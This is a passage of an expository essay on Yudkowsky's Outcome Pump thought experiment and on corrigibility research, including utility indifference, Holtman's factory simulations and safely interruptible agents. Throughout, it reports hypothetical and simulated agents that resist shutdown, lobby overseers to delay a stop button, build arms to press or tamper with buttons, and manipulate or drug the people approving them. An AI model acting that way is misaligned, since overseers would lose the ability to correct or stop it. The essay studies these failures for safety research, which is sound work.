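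This protection makes a safe rescue less likely. With the original 1 in 10,000 chance of a safe rescue before selection, the failsafe lowers the mother's chance of getting out safely from 90.9% to 47.6%. If the failsafe were more active and fired 1 time in 1,000, silent ejections would fall below 1%, but the mother would get out safely only 9% of the time.

The failsafe has an advantage over the regret button that the commenter did not mention. Selection favours futures in which something has prevented a press, because a press leads to a reset, but the run stands when the failsafe fires, so selection favours futures in which the failsafe works. In the bottom row of the table, selection raises the chance that it fires from 1 in 10,000 to about 91%. If the random source might be faulty on any given run, a run with a faulty source would be about one-eleventh as likely to stand as one with a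 working source. A fault already present when the user presses Enter would be more serious, because every run would begin with it.

With the failsafe, the user also does not need to know how likely a good outcome is. If the failsafe triggers with probability *f* on each run, and silent disasters have probability *p*, the chance of ending in one is less than *p*/*f*, even if a rescue is impossible. The user still has to estimate *p*, including disasters nobody has imagined. If someone sets the failsafe at 1 in 10,000 but silent disasters have a 1 in 1,000 chance, they would face a 91% chance of ending in one when a rescue is impossible. But silent disasters happen without the device too, so a long record of ordinary building fires would give some idea of how rare they are.

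### Which futures are likely before selection

All these limits depend on the base distribution. Thomas took his from experience, in which firefighters rescue people and buildings seldom explode. His main critic replied that the device would draw its futures from physics rather than from what people expect, and that very different outcomes might be more likely once the user asked for something unlikely.

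The critic first suggested that a device might favour outcomes that required changing the least matter or using the least energy, but later accepted that this one reruns events. If the same starting conditions always led to the same result, rerunning events would change nothing. The critic therefore assumed that quantum uncertainty makes the runs differ, and guessed that the device would grant the wish by moving particles close to the smallest distance needed. The critic thought this was more likely to cause an explosion than to bring the fire brigade five minutes early.

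Another commenter agreed that small physical changes are the most likely, but concluded that the device would therefore act on systems in which a small change has a large effect. The gas main would not have to explode. Corrupted sensors could make the machine record a success while the mother stayed where she was. A change in a firefighter's brain could make the crew set out earlier, or a change in the mother's brain could make her jump.

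The critic doubted that brains were so easy to alter. Brains are quite redundant, and the critic thought that changing someone's intentions would require moving a lot of matter, whereas a chemical chain reaction might need only a little heat in the right place. The reply was that a neuron is tiny compared with a hole large enough to cause an explosive gas leak, and that the leaked gas could drift anywhere. An explosion would be more plausible if the basement were full of TNT. The critic had meant very precise temperature increases that set off a chain reaction, not a hole, and admitted having no proof and little confidence in anyone's reasoning about such improbable events.

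Another commenter, who imagined the device acting on quantum branches, thought a gas explosion would need much less random noise than having the mother pass through a wall. Steering firefighters' brains might also be easy, but that would help only if some were close enough to arrive in time.

Thomas eventually agreed that the device would sample from physics rather than from his own expectations. He thought his argument still held unless physics had already made the mother's death almost certain when the user pressed Enter, or the building already contained something with a significant chance of exploding. He was less sure how much quantum randomness could change within five minutes.

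That uncertainty matters because a statistic about many fires may be a poor guide to reruns of one fire. Suppose firefighters bring someone out safely in one of every 10,000 fires like this. Each fire might have a 1 in 10,000 chance of ending that way whenever time restarts. Or a fire engine might already be round the corner in one fire out of 10,000, while in the others no realistic variation brings one in time. The statistics would be the same, but an Outcome Pump would save the mother in most fires in the first case and in hardly any in the second. The same applies to explosions, because this building's gas main may already be leaking, or it may be sound.

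Much of the dispute depends on how quickly tiny differences grow. Two posts from January 2024 that link to the essay are about whether quantum randomness will affect the 2028 US election and whether a box of gas is predictable after twenty seconds. If quantum differences can change a draught, a flame or a person's decision within seconds, reruns of this fire would begin to resemble a range of ordinary fires, and Thomas's statistics would be a reasonable guide. If the differences take days to become visible, nearly every run would end the same way. The device would then depend on rare physical flukes, and one would have to compare the probabilities of flukes that explode gas, corrupt sensors or alter decisions. Comparing how far particles move would not be enough, because each outcome's probability is the sum over every way of reaching it.

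The essay gives some support to each side. Its coin lands heads on some runs and tails on others, so the result of even a brief toss must vary after a reset. If that much can change, the chance of a passer-by looking towards the building probably can too. But the essay also imagines that a sufficiently powerful pump might bring aliens to the neighbourhood at the right moment. One commenter noted that the aliens might have been travelling for a thousand years, so quantum events after the wish could not have sent them. The commenter concluded that the device is magic and samples from what the user ought to expect, given what they have observed. It cannot use what the user actually expects, because the user never considered the gas main.

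The argument also concerned what the story teaches about wishes. The commenter who suggested corrupted sensors thought that if the device draws from a bizarre distribution and produces bizarre results, the fault might lie more with the machine than with the wish. The critic answered that physics is itself such a distribution. On that view, even a user who worded the wish well would still need to know what physics makes likely.

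Corrupted sensors are the least dangerous route past the regret button. The user can see that the mother is still inside and can press the button, so an outcome with a false reading survives only if the button also fails or the user does not press it. An explosion can itself prevent the abort signal, and so could a small change in the user's brain.

The missed-regret rate also depends on the base distribution, so a user who presses the button in 99 drills out of 100 does not necessarily have a missed-regret rate of 1%. If little can vary between reruns of a particular explosion, the user may press on nearly every run or on almost none. If they would press on nearly every run, the signal fails only through a fluke in a nerve or a switch, and we can't estimate from the drills how often that happens.

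## The view that the device should wait for approval instead of regret

The regret button lets a future stand unless someone objects. Several readers wanted the opposite rule, under which the device resets time unless someone approves. A user lying under a beam can't approve, so the disaster in Yudkowsky's story would lead to a reset.

### Four versions of the proposal

An early commenter under the essay proposed removing everything from the Outcome Pump except the regret button, which would be on by default. Only a satisfied user could switch it off, perhaps by typing a long password. The commenter called this cheating, because users would serve as their own genie. The commenter also admitted that a spontaneous change in the user's brain might make the user hate their mother, but thought a proper rescue was far more likely.

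A reader called quinesie proposed a "2.0 version" of the device in the 2010–2011 welcome thread on LessWrong, the forum that hosts the essay. This version resets time unless someone presses an "Accept Outcome" button within a set period. The user could add rules that automatically reject obviously unsuitable outcomes. The equivalent AI would describe a projected outcome to a human and act only if the human accepted it. Quinesie expected that, at worst, such a system would keep making useless proposals until someone gave it clearer instructions or turned it off.

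The 2013 commenter who combined the random failsafe with a PIN for satisfied users thought nobody should have attached 3D scanners to the device. The remaining risks were that a very odd stroke would make the user type the PIN, or that a gunman would force them to.

Another commenter proposed requiring a signed note. Within a year, a future version of the user, identified by DNA and bodily continuity, would have to write that the outcome was good enough and how many dollars it was worth to them, then put the paper on the device. The only direct reply was that the genie could take over the user's body. If the device favours higher sums, the dollar figure also causes a problem that a yes-or-no answer would avoid, because the device would favour futures in which the user exaggerates or adds a zero by mistake.

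### What changes when silence means no

With an approval button, the device resets if the user is unconscious or the button is broken, whereas with a regret button it treats both cases as success. Pressing the approval button normally requires a conscious user and a working button, so selection makes those conditions more common, just as it favours a working random failsafe.

An approval button therefore makes the user much safer. In the harder version of the invented example, the user ended up incapacitated in about 89% of granted wishes with the regret button. With an approval button, the device can keep a future in which the user is incapacitated only if the user approved before being hurt or something else sent the approval signal.

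The mother's prospects depend on the false-approval rate, the share of bad futures, before selection, in which the user nevertheless gives the agreed sign of approval. Call this rate *e*, and let *a* be the share of good futures that the user approves. If the device resets every future without approval, the odds of good to bad become

(*G* × *a*) / (*B* × *e*),

where *G* and *B* are again the original probabilities of good and bad futures that pass the rest of the test. The approval button multiplies the odds by *a*/*e*.

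Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the user approves 95% of good outcomes and 1 in 100,000 bad ones. The approval button then multiplies the odds of a good outcome by 95,000, whereas the regret button, with its missed-regret rate of 1%, could multiply them by at most 100.

If a safe rescue has a 1 in 10 million chance and the scanners still reject every future in which the mother stays inside, a hundred billion runs would contain about 10,000 safe rescues and 100 million violent ejections. The user would approve 9,500 of the rescues and 1,000 of the ejections, so about 90% of granted wishes would be good, compared with 1% under the regret button.

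Removing the scanners, as some commenters wanted, would eliminate most of this improvement. The mother stays inside in about 99.9% of runs, and without scanners only the user can reject those runs. The last column of the table assumes that the user wrongly approves them at the same rate of 1 in 100,000.

| Chance of a safe rescue on each run | Good share with scanners and a regret button | Good share with scanners and an approval button | Good share with an approval button alone |
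|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 90.9% | 99.99% | 90.5% |
| 1 in 10 million | 1.0% | 90.5% | 0.9% |
| 1 in 10 billion | 0.001% | 0.9% | 0.001% |

The last column may be too pessimistic, because people would rarely approve while watching the building burn with their mother inside. But even a tiny error rate matters when it applies to nearly every run. The scanners did harm in the story because distance was the measure of success. The same scanners are useful as an extra test that an outcome must pass before the user judges it, which supports quinesie's suggestion of automatic rejections.

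For a rescue with a 1 in 10 billion chance, the approval button fails almost as badly as the regret button did at 1 in 10 million. Waiting for approval lets the device handle less likely rescues, but there is still a limit. The advantage also depends on false approvals being rarer than missed regrets. With these numbers, the approval button does better as long as the user approves fewer than 0.95% of bad outcomes.

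Failing to approve a good outcome does little harm by comparison. If the user withholds approval from 5% of safe rescues, the device resets those futures and continues until another safe rescue occurs.

### When the device itself fails

One person in the welcome thread pointed out that an outcome could both kill the user and destroy the device. Another answered that the result would depend on how the time machine works. If it resets unless a message from the future tells it not to, destroying the device causes a reset. If the device has to survive to trigger the reset, the user stays dead.

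Suppose 1 in 10,000 ejections destroys a device of the second kind before it can act. Those futures would stand without anyone's approval, and for the 1 in 10 million rescue they would lower the share of good outcomes from about 90% to 46%. The approval rule therefore has to apply to the reset mechanism as well as to the button.

An ordinary breakdown is less dangerous when the device waits for approval. If the machine has the earlier 1 in a million chance of breaking on each run, this wish ends in a breakdown about 90% of the time, usually with the mother still in the fire, in a safe rescue about 9% of the time, and in a wrongly approved ejection about 1% of the time. With the regret button, it ended in a silent ejection about 90% of the time. For the user, at least, a breakdown while waiting for approval is close to the harmless failure that quinesie predicted.

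### What a longer password prevents

The first reply to quinesie was that the new rule selects for a pressed button, and a falling object might press it. Another person imagined the building collapsing on the user and a brick landing on the button. The beam that stopped the user from pressing the regret button in the original story could also press the approval button.

A password prevents almost all false approvals caused by bricks. Random key presses match a four-digit PIN once in 10,000 tries and a twelve-digit PIN once in a trillion. If nine in ten of the false approvals in the example come from objects hitting a plain button, a PIN long enough to exclude them would reduce the false-approval rate to 1 in a million. For the 1 in 10 billion rescue, the share of good outcomes would rise from 0.9% to 8.7%. An even longer PIN would not reduce the rate further, because the remaining false approvals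 come from people who know the PIN.

The password also protects only against false approvals entered through the keypad. The device still has to record that the user entered the right code. The same reply to quinesie mentioned that a cosmic ray might flip a bit in the computer that stores the approval, which no password would prevent.

In response, quinesie argued that people normally ignore cosmic rays when looking for the cause of a computer error. For the AI version, the relevant accident would be a flipped bit that led the machine to persuade a human panel to do something bad. Quinesie said this had to be less likely than a flipped bit anywhere that led a panel to a bad decision. The critic agreed, since the first accident is a special case of the second, but said this did not show that an accepted outcome would be good.

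The critic has the stronger argument. A programmer can ignore cosmic rays because ordinary bugs are far more common, but the Outcome Pump discards common results when they fail its test. The risk from cosmic rays therefore depends on how the chance of a flipped bit compares with the chance of a rescue. If the rescue is easy, cosmic rays hardly matter, but if it is unlikely enough, a flipped bit might be the most common way to get an approval.

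### Approval under pressure or from an altered mind

A gunman can extract any PIN that the user remembers, but a user who understands the device has a good reason to refuse, because without approval it will reset time and undo whatever the gunman does. The threat works only if the user panics, doubts the device or can't bear to wait until the deadline. Coercion was easier with the regret button, because an attacker only had to keep the user away from it.

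Hospitals use a similar safeguard in patient-controlled pain relief, where a pump gives an opioid dose when the patient presses a button. If the pump gives nothing between presses, patients who become too drowsy to press stop receiving the drug before they reach a dangerous dose. The safeguard fails when a relative or nurse presses the button for a sleeping patient, because the pump responds as if the patient had pressed it. A PIN that only the patient knew would prevent some of these presses, but it would not help if the patient were confused.

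The early commenter's example of a user who suddenly hates their mother is an extreme case of an altered mind. Shock, a head injury or strong medication could also lead someone to approve an outcome they would otherwise reject, and these are much more common near a burning building. The DNA test in the signed-note proposal would not rule out such approvals, because the confused person is still the user.

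Someone else in the welcome thread worried about an AI that deliberately altered people, leaving them helpless but blissfully happy to press "Accept Outcome" over and over. A maximiser could do this, whereas the Outcome Pump can only select from changes that might happen anyway.

### Persuasion and the meaning of consent

Another early commenter suggested asking a genie for any path that ends with the user saying, without coercion, "thanks genie, great job". A commenter others call Nick replied that defining coercion would be as exhausting as defining the wish. Forbidding the genie to manipulate the user's brain except through the senses would be a big first step, but it would still allow a powerful argument that the user doesn't really want their mother to live.

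Someone asked whether Nick meant arguments that convince people by giving good reasons, in which case the user might be right to change their mind. Nick meant arguments that persuade people regardless of merit. The questioner doubted that these could exist, except where they flattered a person's existing biases. Nick wasn't sure either, but thought it safer to assume that they could, and pointed to the AI-box experiments. In these role-playing exercises, Yudkowsky played a confined AI and persuaded some of the people guarding it to let it out.

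The Outcome Pump could get approval without a highly persuasive argument. Suppose a bystander tells the user that their mother is better off dead. On nearly every run, the user is horrified and withholds approval. On a few runs, the user agrees out of exhaustion or despair, and only those runs can avoid being reset. Afterwards the argument looks extraordinarily persuasive, although it was weak and just happened to work.

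Words such as "without coercion" help if the device can recognise the most obvious cases of coercion. But each borderline case requires a judgement about whether someone's consent is their own, which is much harder to specify than a PIN.

### Harm that the user does not see

Approval gives no protection when a bad outcome looks good. After the burst dam, a user who doesn't know about the flood downstream would enter the PIN as readily as they would leave a regret button unpressed. Suppose 1 in 1,000 of the bad ways out of the building looked good enough for the user to approve. For the 1 in 10 million rescue, the share of good outcomes would then fall from about 90% to less than 9%.

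One commenter proposed asking the genie to describe its plan first. If it described an explosion, the user could reject the plan, and if it left out what happened to the mother, the user could ask. The commenter thought that only an actively malicious genie would leave out exactly what was needed to fool the user. But a process that keeps producing descriptions until one passes could arrive at such an omission by chance, without malice, just as there was no malice behind the falling beam.

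A sceptic replied that people have almost no intuition for judging very unlikely events, whose harm may be subtle or delayed. The proposer answered that ordinary actions carry the same risk. Opening a door to rescue the mother might leave it out of the path of a bullet meant for the mayor ten years later, but nobody refuses to open doors for that reason.

Waiting for approval is a fair answer for ordinary rescues. If 1 in 1,000 of them has a terrible consequence that nobody can foresee, approval leaves that proportion about the same. It works less well when good rescues are so rare that strange events make up most of the outcomes that look good. Another early commenter described this problem in human judgement more generally. Tastiness was once a reasonable guide to healthy food, but the connection has weakened now that companies can search a much larger range of products for whatever tastes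 best. Someone's record of judging ordinary outcomes may likewise be a poor guide to how they would judge the outcomes an Outcome Pump finds.

Users who took longer to decide would discover some of the harm before approving the outcome. They could wait for a doctor to examine the mother, or for news from downstream, before entering the PIN. A deadline like quinesie's limits how long they can wait. The signed note allows a year, but the user could write it in the first minute. The device could also keep a working regret button after approval. This would help a user who learned about the flood a week later, but not one who never learned of it or whose mind had changed.

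### Judging a report instead of a result

In the AI version of quinesie's proposal, the human judges a prediction before anything happens. Falling bricks are then no longer a problem, because they exist only in the prediction. A reply in the welcome thread compared this to the "Last Judge" that Yudkowsky described in 2004, in a document now labelled obsolete. In that proposal, an AI would at first only work out what a friendly AI should do. The Last Judge would read its report and decide whether to let the AI act on it.

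The false-approval rate still matters, since a report can mislead its reader. With the invented numbers, and if scanners reject plans that leave the mother inside, a reviewer would read about 9,500 reports on average before accepting one. Unlike the Outcome Pump's user, who forgets every rejected future, the reviewer could learn from the rejected reports and give better instructions, but might also get tired and careless.

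An AI might also influence its judge. Yudkowsky warned that it could drug the human who holds its button. Matthew Barnett, to whom he was replying, answered that supervisors could almost always stay in control and judge an AI's output accurately. Barnett argued that evaluating work tends to be easier than producing it, and that people could use tools without goals of their own to help evaluate, monitor and control the AI. Yudkowsky said he disagreed in many ways with such proposals, but that they came years after the essay and had no bearing on its narrower point about how much information human values contain.

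Barnett's first argument fits the burning building well. A paramedic can check whether the mother is alive much more easily than anyone can get her out, so expert help would reduce the number of bad outcomes that win approval by looking good. But the argument doesn't address the example of the drugged supervisor, who may have been able to recognise a good outcome before taking the drug. Barnett relies on the monitoring and control tools for that case, and they have to keep working while the AI looks for other ways to get the button pressed.

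## The view that the signal must stay out of what is optimised

An approval button makes the device select for presses instead of against them, so the signal still affects which outcome it chooses. A more radical remedy is for the device to choose outcomes as though the button did not exist, and for a press to take effect afterwards, from outside the selection process. The device would then have no tendency to favour outcomes in which the button is broken or the user is unconscious.

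### A button that restores a saved state

The 2012 retelling, *Value is complex and fragile*, has a button that appears to work this way. When the gas main explodes, the user presses the button and time rolls back. The user asks again, adding "without blowing up the building". Then the mother falls out of a window and breaks her neck. After a dozen more presses, the user asks for her to be sitting comfortably in the next chair within ten minutes, with no physical or mental damage. Thirteen firemen rush into the house. One brings her out safely, and the other twelve die or suffer crippling injuries.

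This button works like a saved game. The user lives through each bad outcome, restores the world to an earlier moment and remembers what went wrong. The 2007 device itself filters out presses, so its user never remembers one. If the 2012 device ignores the button when it grants a wish, the button does not make any single wish more likely to leave the user under a beam.

In the base example, where the button worked fairly well, one wish with the 2012 button would lead to a safe rescue 9.1% of the time, a violent ejection followed by a press 90% of the time, and a violent ejection without a press 0.9% of the time. The missed-regret rate among ejections is still 1%, whereas with the 2007 device the only ejections that remain are those without a press.

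According to the retelling, the wish causes the remaining trouble. A brain is too small to hold a statement of everything its owner wants, and the mother would die before the user could imagine and judge millions of outcomes. The lack of time matters less if the user can roll time back, because they could think for an hour and then return to the start of the fire. They could also press the button again after seeing the injured firemen, a harm the reworded wish did not exclude.

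### Retrying until nobody presses

Suppose the user keeps making the same wish, presses the button after every ejection they are able to report, and stops at the first outcome without a press. Each try has a 90% chance of ending in a press, so reaching an outcome without one takes ten tries on average. Of these final outcomes, 90.9% are safe rescues and 9.1% are ejections the user was unable to report.

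The 2007 device gives the same result. If one try produces a safe rescue with probability *g* and a silent ejection with probability *b*, repeating it until nobody presses produces a safe rescue with probability *g* / (*g* + *b*). The odds are the same whether a machine or a person discards the other outcomes. The user and the saved state together form an Outcome Pump, even if the device that grants each wish ignores the button.

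The user's memory makes a difference only if it changes what they do. For example, they might decide in advance how many times to try. In the table, a user who reaches the limit rolls time back once more and gives up, leaving the mother in the fire.

| Maximum number of tries | Ends in a safe rescue | Ends in a silent ejection | User gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 0.9% | 90.0% |
| 5 | 37.2% | 3.7% | 59.0% |
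| 10 | 59.2% | 5.9% | 34.9% |
| 50 | 90.4% | 9.0% | 0.5% |
| No limit | 90.9% | 9.1% | 0% |

Safe rescues outnumber silent ejections by ten to one in every row. A limit protects the user as the random failsafe does, by ending the process before it produces either outcome.

Counting presses also helps the user judge how hard the wish is to grant safely. In the harder version of the example, where a safe rescue has a 1 in 10 million chance, the first outcome without a press takes about 99 tries on average. A run of fifty presses has a 60% chance in that version, but only a 0.5% chance in the easier one. A user who had thought the two versions equally likely would now have odds of more than 100 to 1 that they were in the harder one, and a good reason to stop. The owner of the 2007 device could never get this evidence. But gathering it is risky, because in the harder version a user who set out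 to make fifty tries would have about a 39% chance of a silent ejection along the way.

Rewording the wish can do more than a limit because it can change the ratio of good outcomes to silent disasters. If a clause against explosions ruled out nine in ten ejections in the easier version and none of the rescues, repeated tries would end well 99% of the time instead of 90.9%.

The user learns only from disasters that left them able to press the button. Suppose their new clauses rule out nine in ten of those disasters but none of the silent ones. The average number of tries falls from ten to about two, so the user seems to be getting much better at wishing. But the share of final outcomes that are good is still 90.9%, because the new clauses have removed only disasters that the button would have removed anyway. Rewording improves the result when visible disasters resemble silent ones. For example,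 surviving an explosion helps the user rule out an explosion that drops a beam on them, but not a flood in a town downstream.

A computer can be restored from a backup, but this undoes only what happened inside the computer. It cannot unsend a message or heal someone a machine has injured. AI researchers have therefore mostly treated the button as a way to stop or correct a machine, but a machine could still interfere with the button.

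### Compensating an agent for a press

The maximiser that jammed its button is one example of a general problem. Arbital's *Utility indifference* describes resistance to shutdown as the default for any agent that pursues goals and understands the world well enough to see that shutdown would leave those goals less fulfilled. The obvious fix is to raise the score after a press until the agent would score no worse than if the button were left alone.

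In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) worked out how to do this without knowing what the agent values. He imagined an AI with uncertain motives and a person in another room with a finger on a detonator. Normally, the AI would have to take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person before it could safely defect. If it were indifferent to the explosion, taking control would only complicate its plan, so it would probably defect while the detonator still worked, and the person could destroy the AI.

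Armstrong's construction puts a chance event, such as a quantum measurement, between the detonator and the explosives. The measurement almost always sets them off but has a small chance of failing to. Take all the possible worlds that share the same history up to the measurement. Let *U*₁ be their average utility if the explosives go off and *U*₀ their average utility if they do not. A world in which the explosives fail keeps its original utility, *u*. A world in which they go off has the new utility

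*v* = *u* − *U*₁ + *U*₀.

The average utility after an explosion is now *U*₀, the same as without one. Armstrong proved that an agent maximising *v* makes the same decisions before the measurement, whatever the probability of an explosion.

The agent must make this comparison separately for each history. The discussion under the online post *AI indifference through utility manipulation* gives the example of an AI that might have a backup copy. Every outcome is worth 2 to the AI, except an explosion without a backup, which is worth 0. If the chance of a backup is 50%, an explosion is worth 1 on average, so a crude correction adds 1 to the value of every explosion, with or without a backup. The AI is then indifferent between exploding and surviving until it learns that it has no backup. An explosion is then worth 1 and survival is worth 2, so the AI has a reason to disarm the explosives. A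 separate correction for each history makes an explosion worth 2, the same as survival, whether or not there is a backup.

The measurement must also have a real chance of failing. If the AI worked out that an explosion was certain, there would be no possible explosion-free worlds to compare, and the formula would divide zero by zero.

In the earlier invented scores, a violent ejection was worth 100 and a safe rescue 99, and only the penalty for a press made the maximiser choose the rescue. With indifference, an ejection is worth 100 whether or not the user presses, so the maximiser gains nothing by jamming the button. But it now chooses the ejection, because the possibility of a press no longer affects its plan.

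Indifference therefore preserves the button as an emergency stop but not as a deterrent. If the user can still press it after 99% of ejections, a rollback would undo 99% of them. But repeating the same wish would be useless, because the maximiser would choose an ejection every time. After a hundred tries on average, an ejection would leave the user unable to press the button. The user would have to change the wish, whereas repeating it with a sampler would produce a safe rescue on some tries.

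One reader in the discussion interpreted the design as making the AI behave as if it were certain that the explosives would fail, and Armstrong agreed. The reader concluded that the AI might not defect early, because it would still have to account for every other way of stopping it, such as a call to the power plant. It would therefore appear cooperative until it could survive them all, and ignoring the explosives would make little difference. Armstrong replied that it might make some difference, because the AI might deal with the other countermeasures first and give people time to react.

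Armstrong suggested a use that avoids this problem. An AI that only answers questions could send each answer through a quantum process with a tiny chance of erasing it unread. If the AI were indifferent to whether that happened, it would choose its answers as though nobody would read them, so it would have no reason to manipulate the reader. This addresses the weakness of asking a human to approve a report, although a report chosen this way could still mislead by accident.

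Several readers doubted that anyone could apply such a correction. One argued that applying it requires knowing the AI's utility function, and that anyone who knew the function would not need to correct it. Armstrong answered that someone can know what a function is without knowing whether its results will be good. Another reader suspected that a real AI would have no separate piece of code containing its utility function. Armstrong's paper adds that an AI able to redesign itself might keep the correction and still undermine it, for example by placing a higher value on defection in situations the correction does not cover.

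### The lottery and the button-pressing arm

A badly designed correction can bring back the regret button's flaw. One reader imagined an agent indifferent to its own death. It buys a lottery ticket with a 99% chance of losing 1 and a 1% chance of gaining 99, so the ticket is worth nothing on average. The agent arranges for someone to kill it if it loses, so it survives only if it wins. If the correction makes death worth as much as the average future in which the agent survives, the plan is worth 99 whether the agent wins or loses.

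This is the same error as treating a silent button as proof of a successful wish. The agent arranges for bad results to cause the signal, then judges itself only by the futures in which no signal occurs. Armstrong's correction avoids the error because the draw takes place before the measurement. A losing agent that dies gets the same score as one that survives, so it gains nothing from the arrangement. The reader accepted this answer.

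A correction proposed in 2015 did make the error. Nate Soares and colleagues, in *Corrigibility*, set out what they wanted from an agent with a shutdown button. It should shut down when someone presses the button, have no incentive to prevent a press and have no incentive to cause one. It should build other agents only if they obey shutdown commands too, and otherwise pursue its normal goal. One design they studied compensates the agent after a press by

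E[*U*<sub>N</sub> | no press; *a*] − E[*U*<sub>S</sub> | press; *a*],

where *U*<sub>N</sub> is the agent's normal utility, *U*<sub>S</sub> is its utility for shutting down, and *a* is its action before the press. Each term is an expected value, given that the press did not happen or did.

Soares and colleagues pointed out that such an agent might build a small arm to press its button, then bet on a coin toss and have the arm press the button if the agent lost. The button would then stay unpressed only if the agent had won, so the correction would give it the utility of winning even when it lost. They concluded that the general problem of building a correctable agent remained wide open.

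Holtman (2020), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, simulated the arm. In the simulation, an agent runs a factory that makes ten petrol cars per step. It can stake one step's production on a gamble. If it wins, it gets twenty cars. If it loses, it gets none, and the arm presses a button that stops petrol car production. With a 30% chance of winning, the gamble yields only six cars on average. An agent using the 2015 correction still took it, as it did at every other chance of winning that Holtman tried.

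Holtman's own correction depends on the state of the world when someone presses the button. It adds the score the agent could have expected from that state if nobody had pressed the button, and subtracts the score it can expect now that somebody has. A lost bet is already part of that state, so the correction doesn't compensate the agent for the cars it would have won. In the simulation, this agent refused the gamble at a 30% or 40% chance of winning, treated both choices as equally good at 50%, and gambled above that. When it gambled, it still built the arm, because building it used no resources and the agent was indifferent to the button press. Holtman expects the agent to gamble without building an arm if building one uses up resources.

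### What an indifferent agent neglects

Holtman's factory also shows why the size of the compensation matters. Each petrol car is worth 2 to the agent before the press and minus 2 afterwards, while an electric car is always worth 1. The people in the simulation press the button after six steps unless the agent lobbies them. The agent can give up one car in a step to lobby them to press earlier or later. Without any compensation, it lobbied for a delay, and with enough influence it prevented the press for the whole simulation.

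In one test, Holtman stopped the lobbying by making electric cars worth exactly 2 after the press. At 1.5, the agent lobbied for a later press, and at 2.5 for an earlier one. Designers would have trouble finding the exact balance in advance, and if people chose the figure when they pressed, the agent could lobby them about that too. Holtman credits the solution to Armstrong's *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (2015), which has the agent calculate the compensation itself. With Holtman's version of that calculation, the agent did not lobby at any level of influence in the comparison.

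Indifference gave the agent no reason of its own to avoid tampering with the button. The agent left the button alone if pressing or disabling it reduced the cars made in that step by 1%, and tampered if doing so increased production by 1%. If tampering had no effect on production, the agent treated both options as equally good. Holtman therefore recommends ensuring that tampering reduces production.

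In the burning building, a plan might stop the user from pressing the regret button merely as a side effect. A bigger explosion could throw the mother further and also drop a beam on the user. An indifferent maximiser would prefer it for the extra distance, and the user's injury would count neither for nor against the plan. Indifference removes any reward for silencing the user, but it does not keep the missed-regret rate at 1%, because that rate depends on what the highest-scoring plan happens to do to the user. Holtman acknowledges the related limit that people may not survive discovering a flaw in an agent's goals.

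One of Holtman's suggestions resembles the approval button. A remote centre would regularly send the agent a signed message permitting it to continue, and the agent would treat a missing message as a press of the stop button. An accident that destroyed the centre would then stop the agent. The agent could avoid being stopped by stealing the centre's private key and forging messages, so the key serves the same purpose as the user's PIN. Holtman's agent does have an incentive to protect the software that checks the messages, because that software is part of the reward function it acts to preserve.

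Planning as though nobody will press the button has practical drawbacks. One simulated agent gave up a step of production to install equipment that would double its output of petrol cars. The press came immediately afterwards, so it never used the equipment. Another agent knew that it would lose its ability to make electric cars after the press unless it gave up one petrol car beforehand. It did not give up the car, and the factory eventually produced nothing.

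Holtman fixed this last problem with a penalty of 10,000 that applied whenever the agent could expect to do too badly after a press. The agent then gave up the car. The penalty also stopped the agent from building a second petrol car line that would ignore the stop command. But it would not stop the agent from building an unstoppable line for petrol engines, because the reward function counted only finished cars.

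The compensation can itself become a target. It is larger when the expected score after a press is lower, so Holtman's first agent built a device that would sabotage electric car production if the agent's reward function were the one meant for use after a press. The agent's actual function combined the rules for before and after a press, so the device would never go off. But the agent calculated its compensation using a hypothetical future in which the device did go off, which lowered the expected score and raised the compensation. The agent then lobbied for an earlier press to collect the larger compensation sooner. Holtman redesigned the calculation to remove this incentive.

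Holtman proved that an agent with the redesigned correction acts on its normal goal before a button press and on the other goal afterwards, provided it can keep its reward function intact. No design can guarantee that in every world. In a simulation of the earlier version, a visitor offered the agent free petrol cars if it removed its correction, and six cars were enough. Adding a penalty of 10,000 for changing the reward function raised the number needed to about 5,000.

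### Learning without learning to avoid the button

Holtman's simulated agent knows from the start what every action will lead to. An agent that learns by trial and error may discover that some actions lead to interruptions and lower rewards. In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong (2016) define conditions under which such an agent will not learn to avoid interruptions, for example by disabling a red button. Roughly, interruptions during training must not change the behaviour the agent eventually learns for a world without them. MIRI, the research institute Yudkowsky co-founded, announced the result in *New paper safely interruptible agents* (2016) and stressed that the agent should not learn to seek interruptions either.

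Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning, a standard learning method, already meets their definition, and that Sarsa, a similar method, needs only a small change. Both methods estimate how much reward each action will bring in each situation. After an action, Q-learning revises its estimate using the best action available in the new situation, even if the agent then does something else. Sarsa uses the action the agent takes next, even if an operator forces it.

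As an invented example, suppose a robot can work in either of two rooms. Work in the first room is worth 10, but on half the robot's visits an operator makes it leave with nothing. Work in the second room is worth 8, and nobody interrupts it. With Sarsa, the robot's estimate of the first room's value settles at 5, so it moves to the second and has in effect learned to avoid the operator. With Q-learning, the estimate is 10, because work is still the best action there, and the robot keeps returning. Sarsa would produce the same behaviour if its updates used the action the robot would have chosen without the operator.

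As a result, the robot using Q-learning earns 5 per visit on average when it could have earned 8. Interruptions also have no effect on its estimates, so it learns nothing from the operator's reasons for them. If the operator removes it because it keeps knocking over a lamp, it will go on knocking over the lamp until somebody changes its rewards.

Orseau and Armstrong also show that even an ideal learner, too powerful for any computer to run, can meet the definition in any computable environment without randomness. These results concern what an agent learns from interruptions, and they don't give it a reason to keep its button working.

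### A robot that keeps or disables its own buttons

Some recent proposals try to give an AI such a reason. In *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (2025), Ram Potham and Max Harms argue that an AI's single overriding aim should be openness to human correction. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026), Heitzig and Potham give the AI the broader aim of preserving people's power to achieve a wide range of possible goals, and expect openness to correction to follow in most cases.

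They measure a person's power in bits. Someone who can reliably achieve any one of *k* goals has log₂ *k* bits, so doubling the number of goals adds one bit. In their example, a robot can enable or disable a pause button and a destroy button. A working pause button adds one bit because the person can combine each of their other goals with a running or a paused robot. A working destroy button adds another bit.

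Using a button has a cost, because the robot's help also increases the person's power. Apart from the buttons, the person has *y* bits while the robot is active and *x* bits, a smaller number, while it is not. The robot assumes that the person will pause it with probability *p* in each step and destroy it with probability *q*. It also multiplies the weight of each later step by a factor γ, slightly less than 1. If *x* and *y* are large, enabling only the pause button is better than disabling both when

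*p* × γ × (*y* − *x*) < 1.

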